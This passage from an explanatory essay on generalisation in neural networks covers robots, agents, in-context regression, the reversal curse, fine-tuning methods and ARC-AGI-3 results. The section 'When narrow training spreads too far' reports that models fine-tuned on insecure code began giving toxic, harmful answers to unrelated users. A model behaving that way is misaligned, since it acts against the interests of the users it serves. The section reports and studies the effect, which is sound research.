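$\beta$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted to the results, and $\alpha$ is negative. The score on the mouse task was about 0.93 with 32 pairs, and the researchers predict that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191. By that estimate, halving the error takes about four times as many rooms. They have not tested the prediction, and a curve fitted to six points may not hold for that many pairs.

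The robots' vision network, DINOv2, had also been pretrained before the robots learned from data collected in those 32 rooms. When the researchers started the same network from random weights, the score for pouring water fell from 0.90 to 0.03. It fell to zero when they used the pretrained network but kept its weights fixed during robot training. So the robot needed both broad visual pretraining and further training that adapted the vision network to the task. Each network also learned only one task, and the researchers didn't test whether one trained to pour water could fold a towel.

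*$\pi_{0.5}$* (2025) describes a robot system that does household jobs such as making beds and putting dishes in the sink. Its designers trained versions of it on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, giving each version the same number of distinct examples. They then tested these versions in mock homes that were new to the robot. Performance generally rose with the number of locations. With 104, the robot did about as well as a version trained in the test homes, so unfamiliar surroundings no longer hurt its performance much.

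But both of those versions had also trained on data from other robots and other tasks. Without this broader training, the robot performed much worse, even if it had trained in the test homes. Leaving out pictures and text from the web made no significant difference to the household jobs, but it made the robot clearly worse at picking up requested objects of a kind not included in its robot training. The robot still had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles.

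Other robot projects had similar results. The robot in *GR-3 Technical Report* (2025) did only modestly worse in four places it had not trained in, including a meeting room and a checkout counter. *UniVLA* (2025) reports that performance kept improving as its designers added more kinds of data, even videos of people. Broad training has not replaced practice on the target task, though. In *RoboCasa365* (2026), which introduces a large simulator for general-purpose robots, the main models train broadly for 80,000 steps and then for another 60,000 on data from the target tasks.

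### A picture, a grid and a room

A learner's world can also vary in how it looks from moment to moment. In *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent* (2019), Hill, Lampinen and colleagues gave a network instructions such as "find a red ball" and a choice of two objects. They withheld certain combinations of colour and shape during training, so the network might learn about red things and about balls without ever having to find a red ball.

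One version of the network learned from still pictures and answered "left" or "right". Another controlled an agent that had to walk up to the object in a simulated 3D room. Both versions had the same training instructions, withheld combinations and structure up to the last layer. On the withheld combinations, the picture version was right 80% of the time and the agent was right every time.

Walking towards an object shows it at many sizes and from many angles, which should make its colour and shape easier to learn. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the still pictures showed the objects from the agent's starting point, where they were farther away, and the network was only 95% accurate even with combinations it had trained on. It also learned from correct answers, while the agent learned from rewards. Still, a poor view alone doesn't easily explain why the network's accuracy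 dropped 15 points on new combinations when the agent's score didn't drop at all.

Hill and colleagues also compared the 3D room with a flat grid seen from above, using the colour and shape task and a harder one. In the harder task, the agent learned to lift ten objects but practised putting only three of them on a bed. It was then tested on putting the other seven there. The percentages below are averages over five agents.

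| Task and world | Trained instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape, grid | 99 | 91 |
| Colour and shape, 3D room | 98 | 97 |
| Putting on the bed, grid | 99 | 40 |
| Putting on the bed, grid centred on the agent | 93 | 60 |
| Putting on the bed, 3D room | 99 | 63 |

The difference on the colour and shape task could easily be chance (p = 0.20), and the objects in the two worlds had different shapes. The difference on the bed task is much more convincing, but I hesitate to credit it to the richness of the room, and the fourth row supports that caution.

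In that row, the agent was still in the flat grid, but it saw only the 5 by 5 patch of squares around itself instead of the whole 9 by 9 grid. This closed most of the gap with the 3D room. Hill and colleagues think it helped because the agent always appeared in the same place in its own view. Limiting the view in other ways did not bring the same benefit. Relative coordinates protected Breakout agents from a shifted picture for much the same reason. So a good part of the room's advantage came from a viewpoint that removed irrelevant variation, and an engineer could have built that viewpoint in.

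Training with more words helped agents apply "not" to new ones. Hill and colleagues trained agents to obey instructions such as "find something that is not a box" in a room with a box and one other object. Agents trained on these instructions with 6 words were right only 40% of the time with new words, which is worse than guessing. With 40 words they reached 60%, and with 100 words 78%. Hill and colleagues suspect that the agents trained with few words had learned "not a box" as a list of the other objects from training, which would work for those objects but not for new ones.

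### A list of tasks or a general rule

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, studied a problem simple enough to calculate what a learner with a list should do, and what a learner with the general rule should do. Each task is a hidden linear rule:

$$y = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{x} + \varepsilon$$

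Here $\mathbf{x}$ is a list of input numbers, $\mathbf{w}$ holds the weight of each one, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. With a single input, $\mathbf{w}$ is the slope of a line. A transformer receives several pairs of $\mathbf{x}$ and $y$ that follow one rule, then predicts $y$ for a new $\mathbf{x}$. Its own weights stay fixed throughout, so it must infer the rule from those pairs. Researchers call this in-context learning.

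During training, every rule comes from a fixed list of $M$ rules, $\mathbf{w}^{(1)}$ to $\mathbf{w}^{(M)}$. A learner that assumes these are the only rules in the world should estimate

$$\hat{\mathbf{w}}_{\text{list}} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\,\mathbf{w}^{(i)}, \qquad p_i = \frac{\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \big(y_j - \mathbf{w}^{(i)\top}\mathbf{x}_j\big)^2\right)}{\sum_{l=1}^{M}\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \big(y_j - \mathbf{w}^{(l)\top}\mathbf{x}_j\big)^2\right)}$$

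This is an average of the listed rules, weighted by how well each rule fits the examples. No predictor has a lower average error on the training tasks.

The researchers drew the listed rules from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 for each weight. For a learner that must handle any rule from that distribution, the best estimate is ridge regression:

$$\hat{\mathbf{w}}_{\text{ridge}} = \left(\mathbf{X}^{\top}\mathbf{X} + \sigma^2\mathbf{I}\right)^{-1}\mathbf{X}^{\top}\mathbf{y}$$

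$\mathbf{X}$ and $\mathbf{y}$ contain the example inputs and outputs, and $\mathbf{I}$ is the identity matrix. Ridge regression fits the examples but pulls the weights a little towards zero, since small weights are more common. When each input is a single number, the formula becomes $\sum xy / (\sum x^2 + \sigma^2)$.

Suppose the training lines all had slope 1 or −1, the noise has variance 1, and the test line has slope 3. The learner is given ten points, all at $x = 1$ and $y = 3$. The squared errors add up to 40 for slope 1 and 160 for slope −1, so the list predictor weights the two slopes in the ratio $e^{-20}$ to $e^{-80}$ and estimates a slope of almost exactly 1. Ridge regression estimates $30/(10+1)$, or about 2.73. After a hundred such points, the ridge estimate is 2.97, while the list predictor's is still 1 because it can only weight the slopes from training.

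When the true slope is on the list, though, the list predictor is better. If the true slope is 1 and the learner has one point, at $x = 1$ and $y = 1$, the list predictor estimates 0.76 and ridge estimates 0.5. Training on a short list therefore favors the predictor that fails on slopes outside the list.

In the main experiment, $\mathbf{x}$ had eight numbers, the noise variance was 0.25, and the transformer was given up to 16 examples at a time. It trained on 128 million sequences however many rules were on the list. With up to about 64 rules, it behaved like the list predictor, doing very well on the listed rules and badly on new ones. As the list grew beyond that, its predictions gradually moved closer to those of ridge regression.

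Since the change is gradual, Raventós and colleagues located the threshold by adding more training sequences without adding rules. The extra sequences moved the transformer towards ridge regression when the list of rules was long enough, and towards predictions based on the list when it was shorter. The switch came between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ rules (16,384 and 32,768). Below the threshold, more training on the same rules therefore makes the learner worse at new tasks and, by analogy, ten more years in the closed room might harm the child.

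Even with 32,768 rules, the list predictor would have a slightly lower training error than ridge regression. The transformer behaved like ridge regression anyway, so the data alone can't explain why it learned the general rule, and its inductive bias must have helped. Consistent with this, a penalty on large weights lowered the threshold, although it also made the predictions less accurate.

The transformer may have switched partly because it couldn't store so many rules, but that can't be the whole explanation. A smaller transformer did switch sooner, between 2,048 and 4,096 rules, which fits a memory limit. However, Raventós and colleagues also tested a blurred version of the list predictor, which treats each listed rule as approximate. Even with the best possible amount of blur, this version did worse on new rules than the transformer.

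The threshold also rose slowly as the tasks became more complicated. It was roughly $2^{14}$, $2^{15}$ and $2^{16}$ for inputs of 8, 16 and 32 numbers, whereas the range of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A learner therefore doesn't need to have seen something close to every possible task. But all the new rules were linear and came from the same distribution as the old ones, so the experiment gives no reason to think that the transformer could handle a parabola. It is also unclear how to count the tasks in a collection of text.

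### When the narrow task needs broad training

The isolated child at least learns to hit the target, but a network trained narrowly may fail to learn even the task it is trained on, at least for some tasks. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) gives an example based on parity, the same even-or-odd problem as the Neolithic hunter's pebbles. Each string had 64 digits, and four switches each selected a different group of four positions. The network had to give the parity of the four selected digits when one switch was on, and of all 16 when all four were on.

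None of the 40 networks trained only on the 16-digit task learned it within 2 billion examples. When the training also included the four small tasks, 27 of 40 networks learned the 16-digit task within that limit, usually within 200 million examples.

The large task is hard because finding only some of the 16 right positions doesn't improve a network's predictions. Even the parity of 15 of the digits doesn't help predict the parity of all 16. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. Once a network can work out the four small parities, the large task only requires combining four results. Networks with two hidden layers learned it faster and more often than networks with one, probably because the second layer can combine what the first has computed.

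More variety may also help game-playing agents on the levels they train on. In a harder version of CoinRun, agents' scores on their training levels fell from 14.0 to 10.4 as the number of levels rose from 100 to 1,600, but reached 16.0 with an unlimited supply. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that the wider range of levels works as a curriculum, in which the agent learns skills on some levels that it can use on others.

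These results concern how fast a network learns a task it trains on, not how well it handles a new one. Michaud and colleagues call their task fairly contrived, and point out that a self-driving car doesn't need to train on a broad collection of text. Broad training helped here because it contained the parts of the difficult task. Four unrelated parity tasks would not have provided those parts.

Treger and Ullman (2025), in *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding in AI Models*, tested whether an early concept can help with new cases. They built on a finding that infants expect a person's hand to go for the same object as before, even if the object has moved, but don't expect this of an inanimate thing. In their simple picture sequences, animate actors such as people followed an object to its new place, while inanimate ones such as suitcases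 went back to the old place. The network was first shown how an actor behaved, then had to predict whether that actor would go left or right when two new objects appeared.

One network received only the identity and position of everything in the scene. Another also received a label marking the actor as animate or inanimate. When tested on actors that were not in the training data, the first network was right 65% of the time (chance was 50%) and the second was always right. Each sequence began by showing how the new actor behaved, so the first network had the information it needed but failed to use it.

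This is good evidence that a useful concept can make up for a lot of data, but not that variety helps. The label divides the actors into exactly the two groups the task requires, so it solves much of the problem in advance. Learning that this distinction is worth making may be the hardest part of what an infant does, and the network didn't have to do it.

### How far richer data can go

Andrew Lampinen, who worked on the study with the 3D room, draws on results like these in *Rich data drive generalization* to ask how many famous negative results about neural networks were "wild extrapolations from training models on toy data". He thinks researchers trained networks on data far less rich than any person's experience and then blamed the networks for generalising poorly. He adds that variety can help even when it seems unrelated to the test. For example, Misra and Mahowald found that language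 models handled an unfamiliar sentence structure better when related structures in their training data had used more varied words.

He also warns against measuring experience by quantity. One standard collection of text contains a single 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times. Counting every copy gives about 3.5 million units of text, or almost a year of a child's experience with language, but only 61 words of content. He suspects that differences in richness also explain some of the remaining data gap between networks and people.

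The argument that narrow data causes these failures is strong where researchers have changed the data and seen the failure shrink, as they have with game levels, rooms and linear rules. It is weaker as a general explanation, because sharing weights fixed the digit-copying network without any new examples, and newborn chicks recognised their object on new backgrounds after seeing it on only one. Some learners generalise from narrow experience, so a failure to do so is still evidence about the learner.

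Lampinen says that the field needs better theories of how diversity helps. In *What cognitive science can learn from AI*, a fuller version of the argument on his blog, he acknowledges that he has seen little evidence from controlled experiments that giving language models sight or a body improves their performance on language-only tests.

A reader of the post objected to its criticism of simple experiments. The reader argued that people in laboratory experiments have already had rich and varied lives, so a simple test can reveal what their brains learned from that experience. If a network responds differently from people when the researcher alters the pictures, it has probably found a different solution. This seems right, but it concerns simple tests, whereas Lampinen's best examples concern simple training. His argument is a good reason to distrust conclusions about networks trained on toy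 data, but a much weaker defence of a network that trained on millions of varied examples and still fails a simple test.

The training data also has to vary in the right way. If an engineer trains the swing-timing machine on balls of every colour and size, thrown from every distance and in all weathers, but always at the same speed, it will still swing late at a faster ball. Varying the speed alone would penalise that mistake, but the engineer first has to suspect that speed matters. More varied balls also can't teach the machine to run to first base, because they contain no information about running.

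## Language models: broad training, then narrow training

A language model is close to the opposite of the isolated child. It learns to predict the next word or word fragment of a text, and developers pretrain the largest models on much of the text that people have made public, including the rules of baseball and plenty of advice on batting. They then fine-tune the models on a far narrower set of examples, such as good answers to questions. These models still fail on adjacent tasks, which suggests that poor data is not the only reason networks do so. Some of the failures appear only after fine-tuning.

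### Facts that a model can use in only one direction

A language model trained on the sentence "X is Y's son" often fails to answer that Y is X's parent. Berglund and colleagues named this failure to get from "A is B" to "B is A" the reversal curse. The same model draws the conclusion easily if the sentence is in its context, the text it receives along with the question.

*Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) treats the reversal curse as one case of a wider gap between networks and animals. The paper takes the term "latent learning" from experiments with rats in the 1920s and later. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water in a maze, but when they came back hungry or thirsty, they rushed to the right place, because they had learned where the food and water were before they needed either.

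The way a language model trains gives it little reason to do the same. Its loss on a sentence adds up how badly it predicted each word from the words before it:

$$L = -\log P(\text{Plato}) - \log P(\text{taught}\mid\text{Plato}) - \log P(\text{Aristotle}\mid\text{Plato taught})$$

Training on this sentence makes "Aristotle" more likely after "Plato taught". But the loss doesn't include the probability of "Plato" after "Who taught Aristotle?", so that probability changes only if the adjusted weights happen to affect it too. Much the same thing happened in Marcus's copying network, where training four outputs did nothing for the fifth. Lampinen and colleagues therefore expect the following pattern:

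| Question | Sentence in context | Sentence only in training |
|---|---|---|
| Who did Plato teach? | Right | Right |
| Who taught Aristotle? | Right | Usually wrong |

To test this, they trained transformers from scratch on invented facts, which let them know exactly what was in the training data. One fact might be that "dax are fiercer than fep", which implies that fep are meeker than dax. The data included 20,000 facts in the forward direction and the reversals of all but 200. The network could recall those 200 facts in the forward direction, and it could reverse a fact that was in its context, but it got almost none of the 200 missing reversals right from memory.

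A shortage of examples probably doesn't explain this, because the network had trained on nearly 20,000 facts in both directions. It could learn each reversed sentence as another fact, and nothing in training required it to derive one direction from the other.

Another test used 4,096 codebooks, each assigning a code symbol to each of 40 ordinary symbols. For some codebooks, certain pairs appeared in the definition but never in an encoded message. The network could reproduce the whole definition, and it could encode messages with the unused pairs when the definition was in its context, but it scored close to zero when it had to use those pairs from memory.

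The researchers also built a version of the rats' maze. An agent learned to find 15 of the 20 objects in each maze and often passed the other five on the way. It was much worse at finding those five when they became its goals, although it sometimes came across them by exploring.

The proposed remedy is episodic memory, the ability to recall a particular past experience. In people, this depends heavily on a brain region called the hippocampus. Lampinen and colleagues imitated it by putting a relevant training document into the network's context, usually with some irrelevant ones, during both training and testing. With this help, the network did very well on the held-out reversals and codes. The maze agent also improved, but it still found the five objects much less often than the ones it had trained on.

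This was an "oracle" memory, meaning the researchers made sure it returned something useful. In one version of the maze, they had to select past routes that began at or near the agent's current position. The results therefore show what a network could do with a good memory, but not how it would find the right document among millions. Irrelevant documents didn't help, so the benefit came from the content and not just from a longer input.

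The network also had to learn to use its context. An eighth of the training sequences in the reversal task showed a fact and its reversal together. When the researchers left these out, the network with the oracle memory got only about 12% of the held-out reversals right.

These networks were small and their facts were invented, but the reversal curse comes from research on pretrained language models. Broad data probably hide much of it, because public text states many well-known facts in both directions. The failure should therefore mainly affect facts that few documents mention. A model can also guess from associations, for example that eagles have wings if every other bird in the data does. In another of the paper's tests, even the network without a memory answered many reversed questions when such associations were available.

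Some models have done better than the theory seems to allow. In a 2023 experiment, Berglund and colleagues trained models on separate documents stating that the Pangolin chatbot answers in German and that Latent AI makes Pangolin. When asked to answer as Latent's AI, the models could reply in German. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that a chain of associations might explain this, and note that success rates in such studies are usually low. They claim only that this kind of generalisation is weak, not that networks never generalise beyond their training data.

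The isolated-child comparison doesn't explain the reversal failure well, because the network had trained on the sentence it needed, while the child had no chance to learn the rules of baseball. A developer can fix the problem by adding reversed sentences to the training set, but has to guess which questions people will ask. A person who remembers the sentence can reverse it when asked, though people also sometimes fail to recall what they need.

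### Learning from examples or from rewards

Fine-tuning can also take away an ability that a model already has. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of fine-tuning a pretrained model with 11 billion weights that handles text and pictures. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and a checking program rewards the correct ones.

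One task was a card game in which the model had to make 24 from four cards, using each card once. In training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the instructions gave these values. With a jack, a king and two 2s, 10 + 10 + 2 + 2 is correct under the old rule. Under the new rule the same sum comes to 28, and a correct answer is 11 + 13 + 2 − 2.

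The other task was to follow written directions through city streets. The model trained on answers such as "north" and "southwest", but in the test it had to answer with "left", "slightly right" and so on. The table shows the percentage of card games solved and the percentage of correct steps in the street task, both under the changed rules.

| Task | Before | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
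|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, shown in pictures | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Streets, described in text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Streets, shown in pictures | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

The drop from 80.8% to 1.3% happened because supervised fine-tuning overrode a skill the model already had. The instructions included the new rule, so the model wasn't missing information, and it could do the task before fine-tuning, so it didn't lack earlier experience.

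Part of the cause is probably the same one that kept the last digit at 0 in Marcus's networks. "Left" was never the right answer in the examples, so training lowered its probability. But reinforcement learning on compass directions never rewarded "left" either, so the two training methods must differ in some other way. A model that trains on its own answers may mostly strengthen methods it already has, while one that copies someone else's answers may have to change more.

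*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) looks for the explanation in the data and proposes closing the gap by filtering the supervised fine-tuning examples. If filtering is enough, the choice of examples matters at least as much as the choice of method. The paper also notes that, in relatively small models, supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers can produce better reasoning than reinforcement learning, so "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" is too simple as a general rule.

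Chu and colleagues' own results also call for some caution. Before reinforcement learning, the model had some supervised fine-tuning, which it needed to produce answers in a stable format. During reinforcement learning, it could revise its answers after feedback from the checking program, and it generalised better when it had more chances to do so. In the card game, the improvement was only a few percentage points, and the model still failed about 85% of the time.

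Someone who spent a year in a job that used only compass directions would still understand "turn left". That suggests a weakness in the network, but the worker would still hear "left" and "right" at home, while the model's second round of training contained only the task. A fairer test would mix some ordinary text into the fine-tuning data, to show how much of the lost ability is due to the narrow second stage and how much to the way the network learns.

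### Step-by-step reasoning outside the training data

Many language models now write out intermediate steps before answering, a method called chain-of-thought reasoning. If these steps were a general procedure, a model that had learned two operations should be able to combine them in a new way. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* with networks they trained from scratch on strings of letters.

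One of the two main operations moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem required two operations in a row, and the network output the result of the first before the final answer.

The networks trained on three of the four possible pairs: two alphabet moves, an alphabet move followed by a rotation, and a rotation followed by an alphabet move. They solved 100% of new problems of these kinds. They solved only 0.01% of problems with the fourth pair, two rotations, although they always got the intermediate step right.

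This may be because every training problem that began with a rotation continued with an alphabet move. The instructions named the second operation, but the networks could ignore that name after a rotation without making any errors in training. For the string ABCD, the first rotation gives BCDA and the second should give CDAB. A network that had learned "after a rotation, move the letters along the alphabet" would write BCDA correctly and then answer OPQN. This is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' description of the networks as copying the most similar sequence of steps from training.

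The experiment therefore demonstrates a shortcut well, but it is a weak test of what networks can learn from rich data. Its three pairs of operations provide very little evidence that any operation can follow any other. In Raventós and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the transformer switched to the general method only when trained on more than 16,000 different rules.

Varying the data helped here too. Networks that trained only on four-letter strings never got a string of two, three, five or six letters completely right, and often added or dropped letters so that the steps fit the usual length. They did better when the researchers grouped the training text in a way that varied its effective length. Networks also needed very little further training on a missing combination to learn it, which suggests they had already learned most of what it required.

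Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned two pretrained models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on the same kinds of problem. The table gives the percentage of completely correct solutions.

| Test after fine-tuning | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of problem as in training | 100 | 100 |
| New combination of trained operations | 8.52 | 0.01 |
| One operation instead of two | 0 | 0 |
| Three operations instead of two | 0 | 0.26 |
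| 5% noise in the problem text | 32.30 | 9.96 |

So broad initial training did not protect these models from the effects of narrow fine-tuning. They could not even do one of the two operations alone, which should be easier. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that chain-of-thought reasoning in general is a "brittle mirage". That claim goes further than the experiment supports, because the models had just gone through the kind of training that ruined street navigation performance in Chu and colleagues' experiment. A model that has learned to produce exactly two steps in a fixed format may have lost flexibility it had before.

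The result carries over to large models fine-tuned on a narrow set of worked solutions. It is much weaker evidence about models trained with varied fine-tuning and reinforcement learning across many tasks. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their letter problems lack the richness of ordinary language and that failures in more realistic settings may be subtler and depend more on the task.

### When narrow training spreads too far

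Narrow training can carry over too much, though the usual complaint is that it carries over too little. Betley and colleagues (2025) found this problem and called it emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they fine-tuned several language models on answers containing code with security holes. The models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also began to give toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

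The change seems to depend on training the model to give harmful answers to users who hadn't asked for them. Models trained on secure code showed no such change, so programming as a subject was not the cause. Insecure code alone wasn't enough either, because models did not become generally harmful when the training data presented it as educational material.

The fine-tuning examples fit both "write insecure code" and "act against the user's interests". They don't determine how to respond to a request for medical advice, just as Marcus's even numbers didn't determine the rule for the last digit. But here the network learns the broader rule.

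Pretraining can explain the difference. A network with random weights has nothing that connects code with advice. A pretrained network has processed both kinds of text with many of the same weights, and some of these probably affect how helpful or harmful any answer is. Suppose that a model's helpfulness is the sum of a shared weight $c$ and a weight for the subject, $u$ for code and $v$ for advice:

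$$s_{\text{code}} = c + u, \qquad s_{\text{advice}} = c + v$$

Before fine-tuning, $c = 1$ and $u = v = 0$, so both scores are 1. Fine-tuning on insecure code pushes $s_{\text{code}}$ towards −1. The slope of the loss is the same for $c$ and $u$, so gradient descent lowers both equally, until $c = 0$ and $u = -1$. The score for advice falls from 1 to 0, although no training example contained any advice. If the network had no shared weight, only $u$ would have changed, and the score for advice would have stayed the same.

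The sum also fits the result with educational code. If the request gives a reason for wanting insecure code, the model can produce it without becoming less helpful, so training need not lower $c$. A real model has billions of weights and may not have a single one for helpfulness, so the sum only illustrates how shared weights could produce the effect.

Shared weights let Elman's network apply what it had learned about "girl" to "boy", and let the digit-copying network handle a final 1. Here they carry over something nobody wanted. Whether the effects of training spread too little or too far depends on which parts of the network the training changes and what else uses those parts. Learning a new fact about Plato may change little outside sentences that mention him in the same order as the training data, while a change in how the model generally answers can affect every reply.

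People generalise this way too. Someone paid to cheat customers, for example, may become less honest elsewhere. But most people could probably write faulty code for a year without becoming hostile to everyone they met, though nobody has run a comparable experiment.

### Unfamiliar games

Broad training should also help a model learn something new. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced a set of games to test this kind of learning. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. This is like putting the child on the baseball field without explaining the game and letting the child play until the rules become clear.

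The foundation found that people could solve all the games, while every leading AI model scored below 1% in March 2026. The best score was 0.37%, by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

That doesn't mean that the model solved one level in 270. The score for each level a model completes depends on how many actions it needed compared with a person:

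$$\text{score} = \min\left(1,\ \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{AI actions}}\right)^2\right)$$

A model that needs 20 actions where a person needs 10 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more. The score is a reasonable measure of how much experience a learner needs with new rules. For the comparison with an isolated child, that amount matters more than whether the learner succeeds at the first attempt.

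Models did very badly on it at launch. The Decoder reports a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with the help of software that people had written for it, but 0% on an unfamiliar one. The software contained a strategy that worked only for the first game, so the people who wrote it had done the generalising.

Scores then rose quickly. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September on the foundation's Standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. This harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects.

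Astra scored 99.9% with another harness, Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations so that they still fit. Astra had the same weights and training in both tests, so the difference came from how much of its earlier work it could still use. OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8% on the official harness and 38.3% on OpenAI's own, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Lampinen and colleagues' networks also did much better when a useful experience was back in their context.

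Comparing scores across the two harnesses can exaggerate how fast models improved. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports did this by comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. On the Standard harness alone, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase.

On 96% of levels, Astra with the Provider Adapter and its highest reasoning setting needed fewer actions than the median player who completed the level. The Decoder's launch report describes a stricter comparison, with the second-best of ten first-time players. Either way, these models no longer need far more experience than people to learn a new game of this kind.

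Some of the original gap may have come from the form of the games. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes five text games that imitate the logic of ARC-AGI-3 games but use short strings instead of grids. It compares the best human play with the best runs of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model that had scored 0.37% at the launch, and does not find the human advantage in efficiency seen in the original games. The imitation is inexact because some of the original puzzles depend on space, but the result suggests that the original test partly measured how well a learner sees patterns on a grid.

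### How new is a new game?

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on earlier versions of the test, explains that the foundation gives top scores only for unpublished tasks, to reduce the risk that models have trained on them. Astra's 62.7% likewise comes from games that are not public. Astra therefore worked out rules it had probably never seen in that exact combination, without any change to its weights.

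But the format and 25 demonstration games are public, so a company could train a model on thousands of similar puzzles without seeing any of the secret test games. The Decoder notes that Opus 5, unlike earlier models, was developed after the format became public. Anthropic hasn't explained the model's improvement, so nobody outside the company knows whether such training contributed.

Results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, give some reason to suspect that Opus 5 was trained on data similar to ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move, but in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Guanghan Ning, who made the test, says these results fit training on data from the same genre, though the test can't show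 what data Anthropic used.

If that is what happened, it resembles CoinRun, where agents trained on thousands of levels did well on new levels from the same generator. This is real generalisation, but its extent depends on how different the new games are. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. It points out that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, and that the same action always has the same effect, unlike in most situations in the world.

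### Whether "out-of-distribution" still has a clear meaning

Researchers could say exactly what was outside the training distribution for the video networks and the digit copiers, because they had produced all the data. This is harder for a model trained on most public text, because its developers rarely publish the data and the collection is too large for anyone to read.

Zhao and colleagues still think the idea explains when reasoning fails. They put an upper limit on a model's error that, like the one in the cow example, grows with the total variation distance:

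$$R_Q(f) \le \hat{L}(f) + 2B\,d_{TV}(P,Q) + B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

$B$ is the largest possible loss on one example, $n$ is the number of training examples, and the limit holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the limit is at least 200% for a combination of operations that never occurs in training. An error rate can't exceed 100%, so the limit is useless here, as it was for the beach full of cows, and can't support the claim that distance from the training data causes failure.

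Zhao and colleagues also admit that nobody can fully estimate this distance for a commercial model, which makes the explanation hard to refute. If a model solves a strange problem, a sceptic can say that its training data must have contained something similar, and if it fails, that the data didn't. Even when researchers control the key documents, as in the Pangolin experiment, one person may call a success reasoning and another may call it a chain of associations.

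It is also hard to tell whether a task lies outside the training distribution, because that depends on how one describes the task, and the training data don't determine which description to use. Almost every long sentence is a new sequence of words but still belongs to the familiar category "English text". Similarly, a problem about rotating the letters of ABCD is new in its notation, but programmers have written a great deal about rotating lists.

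Chu and colleagues avoid part of the problem by using the term only in relation to the fine-tuning data. "Left" was not among the answers in that stage, though it is common in ordinary text. This use is precise, but it means the result shows a model losing access to something well within its experience, rather than failing at something new to it.

The term "out-of-distribution" remains useful if a researcher names both the training data and the missing feature, as in "no ball faster than 4 units" or "no answer containing 'left' during fine-tuning". Calling a task out-of-distribution for a commercial model is usually a guess without access to its training data. Researchers can still change one feature of a task and see whether the score falls, as they did with the paddle in Breakout. A large drop shows that the model relied on that feature, whether or not the altered task appeared in its training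 data.
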